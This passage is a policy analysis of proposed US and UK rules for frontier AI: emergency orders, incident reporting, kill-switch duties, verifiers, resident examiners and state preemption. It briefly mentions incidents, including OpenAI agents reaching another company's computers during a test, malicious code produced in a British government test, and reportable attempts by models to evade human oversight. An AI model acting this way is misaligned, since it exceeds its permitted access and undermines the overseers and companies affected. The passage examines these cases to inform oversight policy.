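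The Secretary could issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination, but would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

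If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued the June order against Anthropic under these rules, the company could have applied on 12 June to have the order withdrawn and received an answer by 26 June. If it had asked for a hearing the same day, it would have had a decision by 12 July. The actual controls ended on 30 June, so the bill would have improved the procedure more than the speed. No court could have reviewed the provisional order before a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds, and Lutnick could have chosen the hearing officer.

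Anthropic's main defence might also have been weaker than it expected. The company showed that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic could still have argued that Fable did not materially add to the danger.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would close off some informal pressure and some uses of export controls. However, the limit depends on the government's stated reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future secretary could cite it again and argue that the limit did not apply.

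### Two narrower bills in the House

On 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on reporting dangerous capabilities, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It is separate from the FRONTIER Act, which has a different sponsor. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9477, with the status "introduced".

Moran's bill deals only with incident reporting. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covered, and their developers would have seven days to report, for example, attempts to evade human oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, or model abilities that could seriously help attackers. Developers would also have to report near misses, where only luck or an outsider prevented an incident. The malicious code that a human reviewer rejected during the British government's July test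 might qualify, if the danger to public safety was serious enough.

Companies might say less in their reports if officials could use them as evidence, so Moran's bill would restrict how the reports are used. Nobody could use a report in a lawsuit against the developer that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use it to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself, and they could bring a case on evidence they had found independently. This protection should encourage candour, but an official who learned from a report that a company had no working shutdown procedure might be unable to order a better one unless there was a particular danger to prevent.

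In July, Moran joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The bill comes closest to a general duty to control access. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would require these companies to be able to stop a model, end users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down.

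The department would also have to consider, but not adopt, a requirement for a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase and much of its content recall the 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues: slowing the model down, disabling an ability, suspending the model, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require companies to write or file a response plan, so a company could have all the necessary technical controls without any rule about who may use them.

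*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the bill is needed. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement, so the sponsors drafted it without knowing about the case. The bill may not fit the case well, because it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model is inside another company's computers, but a clearer definition would avoid the dispute.

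Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident had occurred, so it could not have used this power in June against a bypass that had not yet hurt anyone. Appeals would be quicker than under the FRONTIER Act. A company could petition within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to decide. If it did not respond in that time, the petition would count as refused. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

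If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would invalidate other orders based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing them expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section, so a company facing an order from Homeland Security could argue in court that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

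In August, Rep. Lieu said that continuing break-ins made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Ten gaps in British law

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but developers give it access voluntarily. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting rules existed (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

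The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, and then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British arrangements. Four directly concern access and emergencies: weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release; no compulsory incident reporting; no power to restrict or halt deployment; and too few safeguards for irreversible releases.

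The committee also wants the government to have a statutory right of "model access", which means access for official testers, not control over which customers may use a model. The ten gaps do not include customer vetting or a written response plan.

The demand for enforceable containment follows from the summer's incidents, one of which happened at the AI Security Institute. A containment duty that applied only to developers would not have covered that one, so a British law should also apply to whoever runs the test, including the state.

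Britain has less power over developers than the United States does. The committee acknowledges that most companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. A British minister could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but could not easily stop a training run in California. This may be why the committee combines domestic law with a proposal for an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing one during its 2027 G20 presidency.

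The government does not appear to have published a response by early December. It normally has two months to answer a select committee, which would be mid-January 2027. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already called for legislation, mainly because of discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress.

| Proposal | Access controls | Response plan | Who would see the plan | Who sets the standard | Progress |
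|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Security for unreleased weights; customer restrictions only by emergency order | Required as part of the framework | Commerce and auditors in full; the public with redactions | Commerce sets a minimum, and the company writes the rest | With two House committees since 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | None | None | Nobody; Commerce receives reports only | Commerce decides which models are covered | Introduced 25 June |
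| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to cut off users and shut down | Homeland Security must consider requiring graduated responses | No duty to file one | Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Containment and a power to halt; customer vetting is not among the ten gaps | Not among the ten gaps | Not specified in the ten gaps | Government, accountable to Parliament | Published 18 November |

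### Who decides what is safe enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the Kill Switch Act, thinks the proposals so far leave too much to developers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out six minimum conditions for a federal law. The government must have the final say on standards, models must pass a substantive evaluation before release, and there must be a fair procedure for pausing a dangerous model. If a model has dangerous abilities, its developer must have safeguards that prevent those abilities from being deployed, and these could include customer vetting. The six conditions do not include a response plan. In October, ARI followed them with a detailed framework that would also require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they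 use AI*).

ARI claims that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close. It would require a very large developer to hire a verifier, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its safeguards were adequate and recommend corrections. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. But the penalties apply to failures such as refusing access or not reporting, and the bill does not itself require the company to carry out the corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations might require this, since they have to cover when corrective action is mandatory.

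The bill also sets an unusual test of adequacy, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model that might cure diseases could therefore be allowed more risk than one that writes advertisements. This is a reasonable way to judge a release, but it gives companies a strong reason to claim large benefits, which are no easier to measure than the risks.

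Officials could instead rely on partnership, as Britain does. Developers know more than officials, and they may speak more freely to a tester that cannot fine them. The business committee wants to protect the AI Security Institute's cooperative relationships, but it notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or action when the institute and a company disagree. A government could keep the benefits of partnership by leaving the testers as they are and giving another body the power to issue orders. Companies would probably still be somewhat less frank, because they would know that the testers' findings might lead to an order.

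### Attaching duties to the company or the model

Whom a law regulates matters as much as the standard it sets. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a law should apply to large AI companies, identified for example by their annual spending on research or computing power. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the Trump administration.

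Their main evidence was o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It gained much of its ability from new training methods and from spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold for training computation. Computation is also becoming harder to count. If a company uses one model to generate training data for another, or has to restart a failed run, lawmakers must decide whether to include that computation. States might decide differently, and companies could design their training to stay just under the threshold.

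A company-based law would also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems, so it suits incident response well. OpenAI's trouble in July began with research models it never meant to release, and one team did not learn what another knew. Separate plans for each product would probably have missed both problems, but a company-wide plan could have covered the research.

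A spending test misses a small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one built cheaply by copying a stronger model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of regulation still have a role. Restricting release seems to be one use for them, because what a customer can do with a model depends on the model, not on its maker's budget.

The FRONTIER Act combines both tests, since a company must cross the computation threshold before its spending matters. It therefore has the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, and makes it harder to correct because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods produced a dangerous model with a third of the computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover a developer that had never trained anything larger.

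### Private verifiers, resident examiners and the choice of agency

The FRONTIER Act would leave most inspection to private organisations. All large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, and very large ones would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

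A verifier chosen by the company it examines may be reluctant to criticise it. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. However, the bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed wilful misconduct. That might persuade cautious organisations to enter the market, but it would leave the threat of losing a licence as verifiers' main incentive to be honest.

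A government could instead put staff inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. The November 2026 proposal "A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI" combines hazard levels with examiners inside AI companies. A resident examiner could watch a shutdown exercise, talk to engineers without an appointment, and notice when two teams were not sharing what they knew, which happened at OpenAI.

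Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so placing four examiners at each would take at most 40 people. Finding people with the right skills would be harder than paying them. The examiners would also see valuable secrets, and some might later want a job at the company or come to share its view of the risks. Having examiners on site also would not guarantee that problems were fixed. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners would need a clear route to someone who could issue an order.

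American legislators disagree about which department that person should work for. The FRONTIER Act would create a new post in the Commerce Department, and the Kill Switch Act would use Homeland Security. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relied on the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Commerce already has a testing body for AI models, which would save time. But the department also promotes American business, and after June some companies may see its officials as adversaries. Homeland Security has more experience with cyberattacks than with judging whether a model is safe.

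In Britain, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A single regulator would give developers one body to contact in an emergency. But it would take time to set up, and a regulator responsible for everything from facial recognition to biological weapons might give frontier models less attention than a specialised office would.

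### Replacing state law

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. DLA Piper thought the draft's wording could cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. These subjects make up most of the three state laws. A state might argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not "new", and a court would have to decide.

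The timing is a more serious problem. The bill sets no delayed start date for displacing state law, so that part would presumably take effect at once. Large developers would not have to publish their federal frameworks for at least a year, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving reports. Californians could therefore lose an enforceable framework requirement months before the federal one replaced it. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps state duties in force until the federal duties begin.

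States would probably keep some powers. The three areas do not clearly include an order to shut a model down or a duty to vet customers, so Newsom might still get the emergency power he proposed in November. But California would lose its own right to the information it would need to decide when to use that power. State attorneys general could get some of that information by opting in to receive the federal reports, and the bill would also let them sue developers that broke the rules.

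Supporters of a single standard say that a developer should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, contrasts the bill's uniform rules with a state-by-state patchwork. Ball argues in his own draft statute that such a patchwork is especially hard on start-ups and open-source developers. This argument is stronger for laws that states might pass than for those they already have, because the three frontier laws are very similar and their heaviest duties fall on large developers.

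The developers have taken different positions. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered that summer. It later endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a national standard. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. ARI reports that the three leading developers have since each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

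ARI would let Congress displace state law only in the areas that a strong federal system covered, and only once that system was working. It would also keep people's right to sue under state law. The FRONTIER Act gives this position some unintended support, because its audit provisions closely follow those that Illinois enacted earlier in the same month, including a rule that a company may forbid auditors to take notes. Members of Congress would have had fewer provisions to copy if Congress had blocked state laws in 2025.

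### Cost, expertise and the position of large firms

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hold back American companies in competition with foreign ones. Audits, filings and fees cost money, but a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If compliance cost $30 million a year, a deliberately generous guess, that would be less than 1 percent of this spending. Delay could cost much more, since a developer that releases a model two months late may lose customers to a rival. The bill limits this cost by not requiring approval before a release. ARI's condition that models pass an evaluation before release would make delays more likely.

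Doubts about officials' expertise are harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government, and the FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write several sets of complicated rules. Licensing private verifiers would move some of the work out of government, but officials would still have to judge whether each verifier's methods were adequate. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one received a licence, so the duty would never begin if none qualified.

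ARI also thinks that a market of independent verifiers does not yet exist, so it concludes that the government should do the checking at first and hand over the work gradually. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models and developers take its findings seriously, which is some evidence that a government can build the necessary skills. Its July incident showed, however, that skilled public testers can make the same mistakes as the companies. The expertise needed for incident response is less rare, because an official does not have to understand how a model works to ask who can switch it off and when they last practised.

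Critics' remaining worry is that regulation protects the largest companies from competition, because those companies can most easily afford lawyers and know the officials who write the rules. The sponsors reply that their thresholds spare smaller companies. Obernolte's press release says that tying the rules to large research budgets lets smaller innovators spend their time building products. This reply is convincing for audits and filings, because the heaviest duties fall on the companies that critics expect to benefit.

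It is less convincing for emergency orders, which could apply to a frontier developer of any size. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. Google could lose one model for that long and carry on, but a start-up with a single product might run out of money before its hearing. The power to restrict only certain users or channels would help if the Secretary used it. A rule requiring officials to choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger would also help. The Kill Switch Act requires orders to be "proportionate" to the incident, but the FRONTIER Act does not.
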